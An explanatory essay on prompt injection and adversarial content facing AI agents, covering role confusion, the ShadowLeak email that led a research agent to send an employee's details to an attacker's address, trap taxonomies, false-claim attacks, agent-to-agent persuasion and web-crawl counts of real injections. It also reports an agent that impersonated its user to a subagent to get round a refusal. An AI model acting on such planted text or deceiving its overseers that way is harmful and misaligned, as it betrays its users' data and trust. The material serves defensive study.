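# Adversarial Inputs as the Ordinary Operating Environment of AI Agents

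## How agents come to read hostile text

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps, reading material and taking actions through software tools. Much of what it reads comes from strangers, some of whom write to manipulate it. One argument holds that this is a normal working condition for an agent. On this view, "an attacker made it do that" does not excuse a failure, and resistance to manipulation is part of what makes an agent's goals reliable. Judging the argument requires knowing how hostile text reaches an agent and why a language model would act on it.

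### The agent loop

The independent researcher Simon Willison (2025), in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent built on a large language model as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A large language model is a program that continues text, and a tool is any function it can call, such as a web search, a command on the user's computer or a mailbox. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, gives a four-part definition. An agent takes inputs from its environment, keeps state between turns, carries out plans toward a goal, and changes its environment through tools or messages to other agents. Chu contrasts this with a bare model that takes one input and returns one output, where a filter at each end covers the whole exchange.

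Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. It runs as follows.

1. The program around the model, which engineers call the harness, assembles a prompt: standing instructions, a list of available tools, some facts about the user's computer, and the user's request.
2. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final message for the user or a request to run a tool.
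3. If the model has requested a tool, the harness runs it and appends the output to the prompt.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until a final message comes out.

Each prompt contains the entire previous prompt, with new material at the end. A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls, and a paragraph the agent read at the second step is still in the prompt at the fortieth unless the harness has condensed the conversation to save space. In Bolin's example, the user asks for a diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces a piece of software to its readers. The model requests the file, and its contents go into the prompt a few lines below the user's request. The user presumably trusts this file, but if the project had been downloaded from the internet, a stranger would have written it.

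### Why a sentence can work as a command

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains prompt injection by comparing it with an older weakness. SQL is a language for querying databases. In an SQL injection, the attacker types text into a web form, and the database runs it as an instruction. Programmers can fix this properly by putting whatever the visitor types into a slot whose contents the database engine never interprets as instructions.

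A language model has no such slot. It calculates a likely next token (a word or part of a word) from all the tokens so far, and it processes the user's request and an email the agent has just opened in the same way. In David C's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV asking for approval. Because developers train models to follow instructions, the hidden line can take effect as though the recruiter had written it.

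Developers label the parts of a model's input, but the model's behaviour does not reliably follow the labels. In Codex, every item of the initial prompt carries a role, and the roles have an order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. Agents generally have a further label for tool output, which the model should use as information and never obey. Rijo (2026) is therefore a little too strong in writing, in *Explaining prompt injection*, that nothing inside the sequence marks one stretch as the developer's orders and another as mere material.

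Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether role labels determine how models internally represent text. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the words stayed the same, the classifier could learn only the label's effect on that activity. They then applied it to 200 real conversations in which they had relabelled the users' messages as tool output. If the labels determined the representation, the classifier should have identified those messages as tool output. Across four models, it put the probability that they were user text at 76 to 88% on average, and the probability that they were tool output at no more than 20%. Models represent text that sounds like a user's request much as they represent a real request, even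 when it is labelled as tool output.

Ye and colleagues planted the same command to send out a private file in web pages that an agent had to summarise, and varied the wording around it over 1,000 attempts. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts where the command registered least as user text and in 70% where it registered most.

The four models were small to mid-sized, with between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and the researchers leave larger ones to future work. In another of their tests, an ordinary planted command succeeded at most 2% of the time against every model but one. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the models having learned to recognize familiar attacks, which would leave them vulnerable to unfamiliar ones. David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security engineering, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks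 into using its own. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix this vulnerability the way programmers fixed SQL injection, but that developers can reduce both the likelihood of an attack succeeding and the damage it does.

### Whose words carry authority

A *principal* is a party whose instructions the agent should act on, such as its user or the business that deployed it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists OpenAI, developers and users as sources of instructions, and gives each instruction an authority level so that the model can settle conflicts.

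Everything else the agent reads is *third-party content*: web pages, emails, files, tool results, and messages from other agents. Even an email in the user's own inbox counts, because the user did not write it. Most third-party content is harmless, and the agent needs it to do its work. An *adversarial input* is content that somebody wrote or arranged to make the agent act against its principals' wishes. It does not have to contain an instruction, since a false statement in the right place may be enough.

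*Prompt injection* is adversarial input that works by giving the model instructions. Willison popularised the name in 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, and has tried to keep it distinct from jailbreaking ever since. Willison (2024) complained that people kept confusing the two terms. His definitions are reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*. He defines prompt injection as an attack on an application that joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt, so it can't occur in an application that doesn't combine the two. He defines jailbreaking as an attempt to get round the safety filters built into the model itself. Usage is still loose, and Ye and colleagues, for example, count a jailbreak as an injection when the user's message imitates a source of higher rank.

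| Attack | Who writes the hostile text | How it reaches the model | Who usually suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The person instructing the model | As a request to break the model's own rules | The model's developer, or people whom the output harms |
| Direct prompt injection | The person using an application | As input that overrides the application developer's instructions | The application developer |
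| Indirect prompt injection | An outsider with no access to the conversation | In third-party content that the agent reads during its task | The user |

The last column bears on blame. Someone who jailbreaks a model is trying to get the forbidden result, and the model's maker can fairly blame them for it. The victim of an indirect injection asked for something innocent, such as a summary, and may never learn that anything else happened. Some cases fall between these two. For example, a user may paste a passage from a web page into a chat without noticing that it contains instructions, so the model receives the attacker's words labeled as the user's.

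### An email about restructuring

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) quotes an email that researchers at the security company Radware had used against ChatGPT. The researchers give their own account in *ShadowLeak*. They targeted Deep Research, a mode in which the model reads sources for several minutes and then writes a report. Users can connect Deep Research to a Gmail account.

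In the test, the user asked the assistant to research that day's emails and find anything about the process for new employees. The inbox held a genuine message from the personnel department with an employee's name and address, and a message from the attacker that read like a colleague's follow-up on a restructuring project. The attacker's message contained a short list of chores and, among them, a passage addressed to any assistant processing the mail. The passage claimed that the assistant had permission to submit the employee's details to a company compliance service, which was in fact a web address the attacker controlled.

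The user's request goes into the prompt, the model makes a call to fetch the day's mail, and the harness appends both messages. The prompt now contains a real request, a real personnel record and the attacker's false task, one after another, and the model has to produce the next action. If the attack works, that action is to open the attacker's web address with the employee's details attached. The user sees no sign of this, and security software at the user's company doesn't detect it because the connection runs from OpenAI's servers.

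OpenAI reports a 50% success rate in testing with that particular user request. Radware reports 100% in repeated tests of its final version. Neither states the number of runs. Radware sent OpenAI a more reliable variant the day after its first report and describes the published email as one of several that worked, so the two figures may well be for different texts. Radware sells protection for agents, which is a reason to give more weight to the lower figure.

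Radware's first, blunter attempts failed, and its researchers revised the message until it got through, so even the 50% figure doesn't estimate how often such emails succeed in general. Security researchers call this an adaptive attack, one that changes in response to how the target behaves. Radware reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI had fixed it by early August. OpenAI says that most of the attempts it knows of to extract private information from ChatGPT fail because the model refuses.

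Little of the email looks like an attack. The user had asked the agent to check every source on new employees, and looking up an employee's record is close to that task. To recognize the attack, the agent would have had to know that the compliance service did not exist. OpenAI compares detecting such messages to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

OpenAI also compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can grant refunds and who hears misleading stories as part of the job. The employer expects some of the stories to work, so it caps the refunds. OpenAI, which sells agents, calls the worker's situation an "adversarial environment", which comes close to calling manipulation an ordinary condition of the work. But it uses the comparison to argue for limits on what an agent can do, and does not discuss whether manipulation excuses a failure.

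### From a mock-up to working products

The first warnings about prompt injection came before there was much to attack. By Rijo's account, the company Preamble told OpenAI about it privately in May 2022. Public discussion began that September and mostly concerned people typing at a model themselves. In February 2023, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described the indirect form, in which an attacker leaves instructions in material that a model later retrieves for somebody else. The paper argued that letting a model process retrieved text was like letting a computer run a stranger's code.

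The researchers had to build most of the target system themselves to demonstrate the attack, and they did so before Bing Chat and similar products came out. Their mock assistant could search, open web pages, read and send email, consult an address book and keep notes. All its tools returned prepared content, and none connected to a real system. In one demonstration, an incoming email caused the assistant to forward the same email to the user's contacts, much as a computer worm spreads. In another, an instruction saved in the assistant's notes survived a reset and took effect again when the user asked about the previous conversation.

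Greshake and colleagues also tested attacks on two real products. Bing Chat could read the page open in the user's browser, and it acted on hostile requests in the page that it would have cut off if the user had typed them. The attacks mostly affected what it said, for instance by making it coax a user into giving a name or following a link. With GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, the injections worked in small examples but were much less effective inside larger programs. None of these demonstrations included success rates, so they show that the attack was possible but not how often it would work.

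The mock assistant's tools are now ordinary features. Deep Research reads real mailboxes, and Codex edits code on the user's machine. Chu lists payment services among the tools that agents call. Rijo reports that in July 2026 Google released an agent that books travel and completes forms without supervision. According to Rijo, a hijacked assistant that only writes text produces an embarrassing answer, while a hijacked agent with a logged-in session, a mailbox and a means of payment carries out the attacker's instructions.

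## The kinds of manipulation an agent can meet

The Radware email gave ChatGPT an extra task and a false reason to do it. Attackers can also hide text where only software will read it, corrupt an agent's notes, or manipulate the person who supervises it. *AI Agent Traps* (2026), by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, sorts these methods into six categories by the part of an agent's work they affect. It defines a "trap" as any content engineered to misdirect or exploit an agent that comes across it. Franklin and colleagues ran no attacks themselves, and the success rates they cite come from other researchers, who measured quite different things.

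### Six categories of trap

*Content injection traps* affect what the agent perceives. A person sees the finished web page, but an agent often reads the code underneath, which can contain comments and text that never appear on screen. A website's owner could hide an instruction there telling any visiting agent to write a glowing summary. Verma and Yadav (2025) planted instructions in the code of 280 web pages and changed models' summaries in 15 to 29% of cases, depending on the model.

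Franklin and colleagues also cite a figure of 86% from *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a test of agents that operate a web browser. As *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) explains, the test counts separately how often an agent turns to the attacker's task at any point and how often it completes that task. The 86% is the highest rate at which agents turned to the task at all. They completed it far less often, which Evtimov and colleagues call "security by incompetence". Later papers do not always keep this distinction. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026), for example, quotes 16 to 86% as attack success rates. According to *ceLLMate* (2025), models have also become better at resisting fixed attacks like those in WASP, so the test no longer challenges defences much.

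*Semantic manipulation traps* affect the agent's reasoning without needing a command. For example, a page that repeatedly calls a product the industry standard can bias an agent's recommendation towards that product. Franklin and colleagues give no overall success rate for this category, and much of their evidence is that models share some human biases. In one experiment they cite (Ben-Zion et al., 2025), shopping agents chose less nutritious groceries after reading distressing stories.

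*Cognitive state traps* affect an agent's memory, so their influence can outlast the session. An attacker might upload a document with false figures to a company wiki that the agent consults. Chen and colleagues (2024) report success rates above 80% for planting memory entries that surface only when a request contains a chosen trigger. Zhao and colleagues (2024) report the highest rate in this category, 95%, but they tampered with the prompt itself or the worked examples in it, which someone who can only publish a web page usually can't do.

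*Behavioural control traps* use explicit commands to make the agent act, as the Radware email did. Reported success rates run from about 20% to 93%, but they aren't directly comparable because the lowest is an average for simple attacks and the highest is a maximum for a specialised one. Simple injections that told agents in banking scenarios to email out personal details succeeded around 20% of the time on average (Alizadeh et al., 2025). Commands that looked like helpful guidance for the task exceeded 80% across five web agents (Shapira et al., 2025), and fake notifications on an Android phone system reached up to 93% (Chen et al., 2025).

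The category also includes traps that make an agent launch a helper with a poisoned prompt. Triedman and colleagues (2025) tested a slightly different attack, which made a coordinating agent pass work to agents that the user had never meant to involve, and reported success rates of 58 to 90%. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps" that can easily hijack autonomous AI* gives that range as the success rate for poisoned helpers, but Franklin and colleagues cite the study only as early evidence that poisoned helpers are feasible.

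*Systemic traps* target many agents at once. If trading agents run on similar models, a forged financial report could make them all sell in the same minute. *Human-in-the-loop traps* use the agent against the person supervising it, for instance by making it send so many approval requests that the person stops reading them.

Franklin and colleagues call these last two categories "a more theoretical attack surface", but in an X post quoted by The Decoder, Franklin wrote that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks. The paper's evidence fits the more cautious wording. For systemic traps, it consists largely of economic theory, small simulations and the 2010 stock-market "flash crash", which predates today's language models. For traps aimed at supervisors, the main evidence is a report of an incident in which hidden text led summarising tools to pass on ransomware commands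 as repair instructions.

### Changing the task and changing the facts

The six categories do not distinguish between two outcomes that matter when someone judges the agent afterwards. Some content replaces the agent's task or adds another, so the agent works towards something its principals never asked for. Other content leaves the task unchanged but gives the agent false beliefs, so it tries to do what its principals asked and gets it wrong.

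*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) compares two ways a website selling airline tickets for £100 could manipulate an agent. In the first, the site tells the agent to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper. An agent that obeys has stopped looking for the cheapest ticket. In the second, the site promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. If the promise is false, an agent that believes it will overpay while still looking for the cheapest ticket. Because the agent has kept the user's goal, its mistake is harder to describe as a failure of its goals. The text also contains no command for a filter to detect.

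Many attacks do both. The Radware email used false claims to support its instructions, and the agent could carry out those instructions and still write the report the user had asked for. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) treats whether the original task can still be completed as only one of nine dimensions along which injections vary. *AgentLSD* (2026), a test for AI agents that do security work, includes both decoy objectives and fabricated evidence that leads an agent to a wrong conclusion.

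*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) compares attacks that use commands with attacks that use false claims, holding the harm constant. In one of its 90 cases, the user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to base the refund on the platform's order record, which authorises about 900 dollars. The buyer's evidence, which the agent has to read, contains text meant to raise the refund to about 1,075 dollars.

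The researchers wrote several versions of each attack, all aimed at the same wrong result but each targeting a different part of the decision. They ran 1,343 such attacks on five models in simulated office work, software maintenance and online sales. The table uses the refund case as its example, and its percentages are averages over the five models and all the cases.

| What the planted text targets | Example from the refund case | Success with no defence | Success with a detection filter |
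|---|---|---|---|
| The objective | An order to pay the larger sum | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The rule for deciding | A false policy that adds repair costs | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| The available options | A claim that the system rejects smaller sums | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| The consequences | A warning that the buyer will otherwise reverse the payment | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The meaning of a record | A claim that the recorded sum leaves out an allowance | 12.4% | 9.5% |
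| The current facts | A claim that the larger sum is the authorised one | 18.6% | 12.1% |

With no defence, three of the five kinds of false claim worked better than orders and two worked worse. The difference was larger when Zhang and colleagues added a filter meant to remove injected text from tool results. Orders then almost stopped working, while false claims about the facts kept about two-thirds of their success and false readings of a record kept about three-quarters. In the runs that the researchers examined closely, on two of the models, the filter fully removed 78 to 85% of the orders but only 26 to 34% of these two kinds of claim. A false figure in a buyer's evidence looks like any other figure there. Rewording the attacks to make them harder to detect did not change the pattern.

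The models were also less likely to recognise false claims as manipulation. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted an order, it explicitly called the text manipulative 69% of the time. It did so least often for false facts and false readings, even though it resisted those too.

Two features of the design limit what the table can establish. Every attack concerned a decision the agent was already making, so even the orders were milder than a command to abandon the dispute and email somebody a file. The user also always named the source that settled the matter, so a careful agent could catch the false claim. Ordinary users seldom name such a source, and false beliefs may well be more effective in practice. The models were also at least a generation behind the newest, and the differences between rows are more likely than the percentages to apply to newer models.

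Schlichtkrull tested how agents handle manipulative documents when nobody tells them which sources to trust. In 60 invented scenarios, a search had returned a manipulative document, and the agent had to decide whether to include it in a summary for the user. The 19 models included between 61.7% and 98.3% of these documents. When given a fact-check and a warning about the source, no model included more than 31.7%, and eight included none. The models could evidently use such information once they had it, but a deployed agent would have to spend time and money finding it and decide which of the many claims it reads are worth checking.

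### Attacks that resemble ordinary persuasion

According to OpenAI, early attacks could be as simple as editing a Wikipedia article to include a direct instruction to AI agents, and models often obeyed. Newer models are less vulnerable to this, and OpenAI finds that the most effective attacks on real systems increasingly resemble social engineering, the deception and pressure that fraudsters use to get people to hand over money or passwords. OpenAI gives the restructuring email as an example.

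OpenAI gives no counts, so this is one company's impression of the attacks it knows about, though it fits Ye and colleagues' results on commands that sound like a user's own request. Sources differ on whether to treat the newer attacks as a separate problem. *When Bots Take the Bait* presents the social engineering of web agents as a threat distinct from prompt injection. OpenAI instead approaches all prompt injection the way companies already approach fraud against their staff.

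OpenAI adds that filters that sort incoming text into attacks and normal input do not usually catch these messages. Such filters need a feature that attacks have and honest text lacks, and attacks used to contain commands addressed to the machine. Without those commands, attacks, advertisements and lies become hard to tell apart. Schlichtkrull gives the example of a notice that airline tickets are 10% cheaper on a certain website. It may be a useful tip, an exaggerated advertisement or a fraud, and the words can be identical in all three cases. The cases differ in whether the claim is true and what its author intends, neither of which is visible in the text.

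Developers cannot solve the problem by making agents harder to persuade in general, because an agent that no web page could influence would be useless for finding cheap tickets. Schlichtkrull calls persuadability "a feature, not a bug". Franklin and colleagues expect manipulation from companies that plant hidden product endorsements, as well as from criminals who steal data and states that spread disinformation. They warn that a trap may be indistinguishable from harmless persuasive language.

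*On Task, Off Track* (2026) proposes a rule that third-party content may inform an agent's task but cannot by itself authorise a departure from it. This rule covers the website that tells an agent to ignore cheaper competitors, but not the false promise of a refund, because an agent that believes the promise never departs from its task.

Zhang and colleagues instead count planted content as an injection when it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. A buyer has no authority over the size of a refund, so a false refund policy in the buyer's evidence is an injection even if it contains no command. A false statement on a matter that the source is entitled to settle counts as misinformation. For example, if the user had asked only for the buyer's stated reason for wanting a refund, a false account of the damage would have been misinformation.

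An agent can sometimes apply the authority test without knowing whether a claim is true, which is an advantage, but the test handles some cases awkwardly. Schlichtkrull's ticket seller is presumably the authority on its own refund policy, so its lie would be misinformation, even though it costs the user as much as an injection would. Taken literally, the test would also cover every advertisement, since each one tries to influence a purchase that is not the seller's to decide. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiment by including only cases in which the user has said which source decides. In other cases, the number of attacks a researcher finds will depend partly on which texts the researcher is willing to call attacks.

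### Messages from other agents

Agents increasingly read text that other agents have written. An agent sending a message, unlike someone writing a web page, can answer objections, try again with a new argument, or claim to be a colleague. Several senders can also support one another. Franklin and colleagues cite work by Cui and Du (2025) in which a group of fake agents posed as independent voices and pushed the others towards a wrong consensus. They also cite a simulation by Gu and colleagues (2024) in which a single adversarial image in one agent's memory spread through conversations between pairs of agents until almost all the agents were misbehaving.

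*CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies persuasion between agents in a simulation of a simplified New York City. In it, 150 "Blue" agents try to reach assigned destinations without passing certain billboards, while 100 "Red" agents talk to them and try to steer them past the billboards, as if to earn advertising revenue. The agents' identities are hidden, and Blue agents give one another good directions, so a Blue agent that ignored everybody would lose useful help.

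All 250 agents started as copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In each of ten rounds, the researchers ran the simulation, sorted examples of the agents' behaviour into desirable and undesirable, and trained the agents on them. They trained Blue agents to reach their destinations and avoid billboards, and Red agents to exploit whatever weaknesses remained.

Training raised the share of Blue agents that reached their destinations from 46.0% to 57.3% in the tenth round. But the share that passed a billboard at some point, which Sinha and colleagues call susceptibility, never fell below 70.7%. Yet in every round, when a Red agent recommended a billboard location, Blue agents went somewhere else on their next move more than 90% of the time.

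To find out how the agents still ended up at billboards, the researchers classified 1,500 recorded episodes by rule of thumb. Red agents eventually manipulated 84.6% of the Blue agents that at first rejected a malicious suggestion. Blue agents that accepted a suggestion did so on average only 1.35 turns after their first contact with a Red agent. The most common pattern was repeated steering, which appeared in 673 episodes and had a susceptibility of 93.9%. Misleading advice that sounded helpful appeared in 335 episodes and had a susceptibility of 61.8%. Susceptibility was 56.6% after a single contact with a Red agent and 94.8% after several.

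The 84.6% sounds worse than it is when it appears alone. Most Blue agents passed a billboard whatever they did at first, so the figure shows that an early refusal gave little protection, not that refusing made matters worse. Susceptibility also counts every visit to a billboard, including those by agents that happened to wander past. Measuring how many visits the Red agents caused would require a comparison with a city without them. The effect of repeated contact is also uncertain, because the researchers compared existing episodes rather than assigning agents to receive one contact or several. An agent that is lost for a long time will meet more Red agents and pass more billboards, even if the Red agents' advice has no effect.

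Sinha and colleagues found manipulation hard to identify. In a separate exercise, they asked three larger models to rate the agents' journeys. The models agreed fairly well on how directly an agent had pursued its destination, scoring 0.648 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but their agreement on how far it had given in to manipulation was only 0.204. The researchers explain that a harmless detour and a subtle diversion can look much the same in the record.

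These results come from one family of small models on one map, so the percentages are a poor guide to how today's large agents would behave. The gap between the two measurements is more likely to hold for them. If testing had stopped after the first suggestion, these agents would have appeared more than 90% resistant, but most of them later passed a billboard.

Deceptive messages can come from another agent in the same system, without an outside attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a case in which a subagent, a helper started by the main agent, declined to post a code review because a message from a peer did not count as the user's consent. The main agent then started a new subagent, posed as the user, and claimed to have written the review personally. The user had typed only the word "post". An automatic check blocked the command. Anthropic found behaviour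 of this general kind, in which the model got round restrictions to finish a user's task, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

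## How often agents meet hostile content

Agents met most of the attacks described so far in tests, where researchers had built them. Whether hostile text is a normal working condition depends on what agents meet outside tests. The public web is the easiest place to look, because anyone can download a copy of much of it.

### Counting injections on the web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 12,075 prompt injections on 9,676 web pages, out of 1.2 billion pages searched. The pages searched came from 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website) and made up about half of the October 2025 archive of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. A program looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, such as variations on a command to ignore earlier instructions, and found 27,860 matches. Two reviewers then reached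 the final count by removing the tutorials, news stories and code samples that only quoted an attack. They judged similar matches in groups and read the remaining doubtful ones individually.

The researchers also used Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, which brought the totals to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. The extra pages help describe what injections look like, but they can't be used to estimate how common injections are, because the researchers retrieved only pages that already matched one of the phrases.

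| Apparent aim | Injections | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 7,311 |
| Running commands, for example to delete a database (also included in the row above) | 157 | 141 |
| Keeping personal information or copyrighted text from reuse | 4,093 | 3,358 |
| Exposing automated visitors | 3,096 | 2,356 |
| Replacing the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 1,460 |
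| Promoting a product, page or job candidate | 1,521 | 1,257 |
| Extracting secrets | 13 | 10 |

An injection can have several aims, so the rows add up to more than the totals. The most common wording, an instruction for the model to return random numbers, appears 3,504 times, and 54 templates account for 95% of the injections. Website operators placed 81% of the injections in the crawl, and the main targets were programs that collect text from the web. A notice meant to stop such a program counts as an adversarial input because its purpose is to prevent an agent from doing what its principals want. But its writer may simply be defending their own work, and few of the 15,387 injections closely resemble the Radware email.

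About 70% of the injections are in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as code comments, descriptions written for search engines, and HTTP headers (technical lines that a server sends with the page). The share invisible to a human visitor rises to 87% when text that is too small, too faint or covered by something else is included.

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether 13 models would follow 100 different injections. They asked the models to summarise the pages containing the injections, and gave them each page in four formats. Small models followed 8% of the injections when the page was in plain text, which removes the clues that a passage was hidden. Closed commercial models followed 0.6% across all four formats. The models could only write summaries, so the test does not measure what an agent with tools would do.

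### What one agent would meet

A rate of 9,676 pages in 1.2 billion is about one in 124,000. The larger total of 11,722, which includes the pages from Censys and Shodan, would give about one in 100,000. At the lower rate, an agent that read 1,000 pages a day, drawn at random from the crawl, would encounter an injection about once every 124 days. At 50 pages a day, it would encounter one about once every almost seven years. A million agents each reading 1,000 pages a day would together encounter about 8,000 pages with injections daily.

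Most of these would be requests for nonsense. The single agent would meet one of the 141 pages with commands to run every 23 years, and the million agents together would meet about 120 a day. For the ten pages meant to extract secrets, the rates are one every 330 years and about eight a day. The true rates in the crawl are probably lower, because some of those pages may have come from Censys and Shodan.

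The injections are heavily clustered, which these averages don't show. The 9,676 pages belong to only 285 hosts, and one host repeated a single template on 548 pages. Many agents might never visit any of these hosts, while an agent cataloguing one of them could encounter hundreds of injections in an afternoon.

### Why agents do not read a random sample

Two facts suggest that the calculation above overstates how often agents meet injections. Agents usually start from a search engine or a site the user has named, so the pages they visit are more popular than those in a crawl. Khodayari and colleagues found lower injection rates among the 10,000 most popular domains, and the highest rates among domains ranked between 100,000th and millionth. Many agents also receive only a page's text, without the HTTP headers, which carried about 45% of the injections in the crawl.

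Data from Common Crawl may understate how often agents meet hostile content. Job listings and shopping sites had higher rates of it even among popular domains, and people send agents to look for jobs and goods. A site can also show hostile text only to visitors it recognises as AI, and give the crawler a clean page. Common Crawl leaves out email, most social media and pages behind a login.

Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound because their phrase list misses attacks in images, in most languages other than English, and in unfamiliar wording. The bound applies only to injections in the crawl, so these data don't show whether a typical agent meets injections at a higher or lower rate than one in 124,000.

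The phrase list affects which kinds of attack the study finds, as well as how many. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections try to replace the model's task outright rather than subtly persuade it. But their search looked for commands to ignore earlier instructions, so it would mostly find attacks of that kind. It would miss a message that reads like a colleague's follow-up, or a false statement about a price, because these contain none of the phrases. Both OpenAI and Zhang and colleagues found such attacks the hardest to filter out.

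A newer count found far fewer injections in headers. For *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) scanned the headers of 217 million Common Crawl responses on behalf of Signals Corps, a company that sells security for agents. In October 2026 she reported 7,959 sites whose headers address AI agents, but only 30 injection attempts. Khodayari and colleagues had found 5,408 header injections in a sample five to six times as large. Part of the difference may come from the unit of counting, since one server setting can add the same header to thousands of pages. Khodayari and colleagues also counted every header match as an injection without reviewing it.

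A week later, Andrews's company reported on llms.txt, a file that some websites provide specifically for AI agents. It found injection attempts in the files of only two of 113,457 sites.

### From pranks to attempted theft

Google searched several monthly versions of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages, and published its findings in April 2026. It looked for well-known phrases, used its Gemini model to judge whether each passage seemed out of place, and had people check the results. Most of the passages it found were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, self-promotion or attempts to keep agents away. One site tried to lure AI readers to a second page that never finishes loading.

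A small number of injections tried to steal data, and some tried to delete the files on the user's machine. Google considered the file-deleting example it published unlikely to work, and it saw few attacks as advanced as those that researchers had published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no count, so the rise could be a few pages or a few thousand. If growth continued at that pace for a year, malicious pages would roughly triple but would still be rare, because they started from such a low base.

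Security companies have searched for serious cases, and they have a commercial reason to find them. Palo Alto Networks, whose research team is Unit 42, sells security products, as do Forcepoint, Zscaler, Barracuda and Cloudflare.

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, from March 2026, describes twelve cases on live websites. One page tells an agent to send 5,000 dollars through PayPal, and another tells it to buy running shoes. A third advertises military glasses at a fake discount and contains 24 separate attempts to get an AI ad reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of this kind of attack fooling a working ad reviewer. In its wider data, the most common intents were producing irrelevant output (28.6%), destroying data (14.2%) and getting past content moderation (9.5%). Unit 42 does not give the number of cases behind these percentages.

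In April 2026, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* presented ten examples that Forcepoint had found, including the same PayPal page. Several look like jokes. One is an instruction to write a poem about corn, another is to repeat the word "cows", and a third is labeled "AI funnies" in the page's code. Sewani classifies the corn poem as a denial-of-service attack because it is meant to stop the agent from answering questions about the page. That is technically fair, but it makes the list sound more dangerous than it is. Sewani also writes that every case ends in a real-world action, but doesn't identify an agent that took one.

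Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the Google and Forcepoint findings and notes that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint takes the similar wording on different sites as a sign of organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues saw much more of this repetition but concluded only that the practice is becoming routine, since people can copy a well-known phrase without coordinating.

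The best evidence of an organised attempt to steal money comes from Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026), which describes a website posing as the documentation for a piece of Python software. The site contains hidden instructions for an agent working on a programming task to buy a three-dollar licence key to fix an error, with steps for paying by card or in cryptocurrency. The site's owner filled the page with search terms so that it would rank highly when an agent looked for that software.

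Zscaler linked the site to an account on GitHub, a code-sharing service, with ten repositories that each point to a similar website. One of those websites is the running-shoe page on Unit 42's list. That page was therefore probably part of a larger effort by one person or group, though it had looked like an isolated case in March. Because the companies' lists overlap, adding them up would count some sites twice.

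In Zscaler's sandbox, 4 of 26 models made the payment. It is unclear whether any agent outside the sandbox did. The cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site asks for, and Zscaler suggests that these payments may come from earlier attacks. The site also shows the payment options to human visitors, so a person could have made even a payment that matched the requested amount.

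Web crawls do not cover attacks that arrive by other routes, such as email. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a campaign that the email security company Barracuda described in October. The email looked like internal correspondence and carried a password-protected attachment for the recipient to open. It also contained hidden instructions for the recipient's AI assistant. If the recipient overlooked the email, the assistant might still present it as legitimate or urgent when summarizing the inbox. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

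Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes scripts uploaded to its computing platform to relay internet traffic. One of them contained thousands of lines of notices, in several languages, assuring AI code reviewers that the program was legitimate. Unlike an agent that looks up train times, an agent that reviews code, advertisements or job applications reads work by some people who gain directly from deceiving it. These reviewing agents may well meet hostile text far more often than a random reader of the web, though neither Cloudflare nor Unit 42 gives a rate for them.

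### The case for calling it rare

A sceptic can accept all these findings and still deny that hostile content is routine. On the public web, fewer than one page in 100,000 contains a recognisable injection. Most injections are pranks or attempts to keep scrapers away, and only 13 of 15,387 were attempts to obtain secrets. Commercial models seldom followed the injections that Khodayari and colleagues tested. None of the reports above identifies a person or company that lost money or data to an injection. Several of the most alarming accounts come from companies that sell protection.

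The main reply is that public web pages are a poor place to look for attackers, because attackers go where there is something to gain. Someone who wants one company's personnel records has no reason to publish the attack where any crawler can find it. An email to that company, like Radware's, reaches the right agent and leaves no public copy. Google expects attacks to increase because agents are becoming more valuable targets as they become more capable, and because automation makes attacks cheaper. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals were developing injection tools aimed at agents by August 2026.

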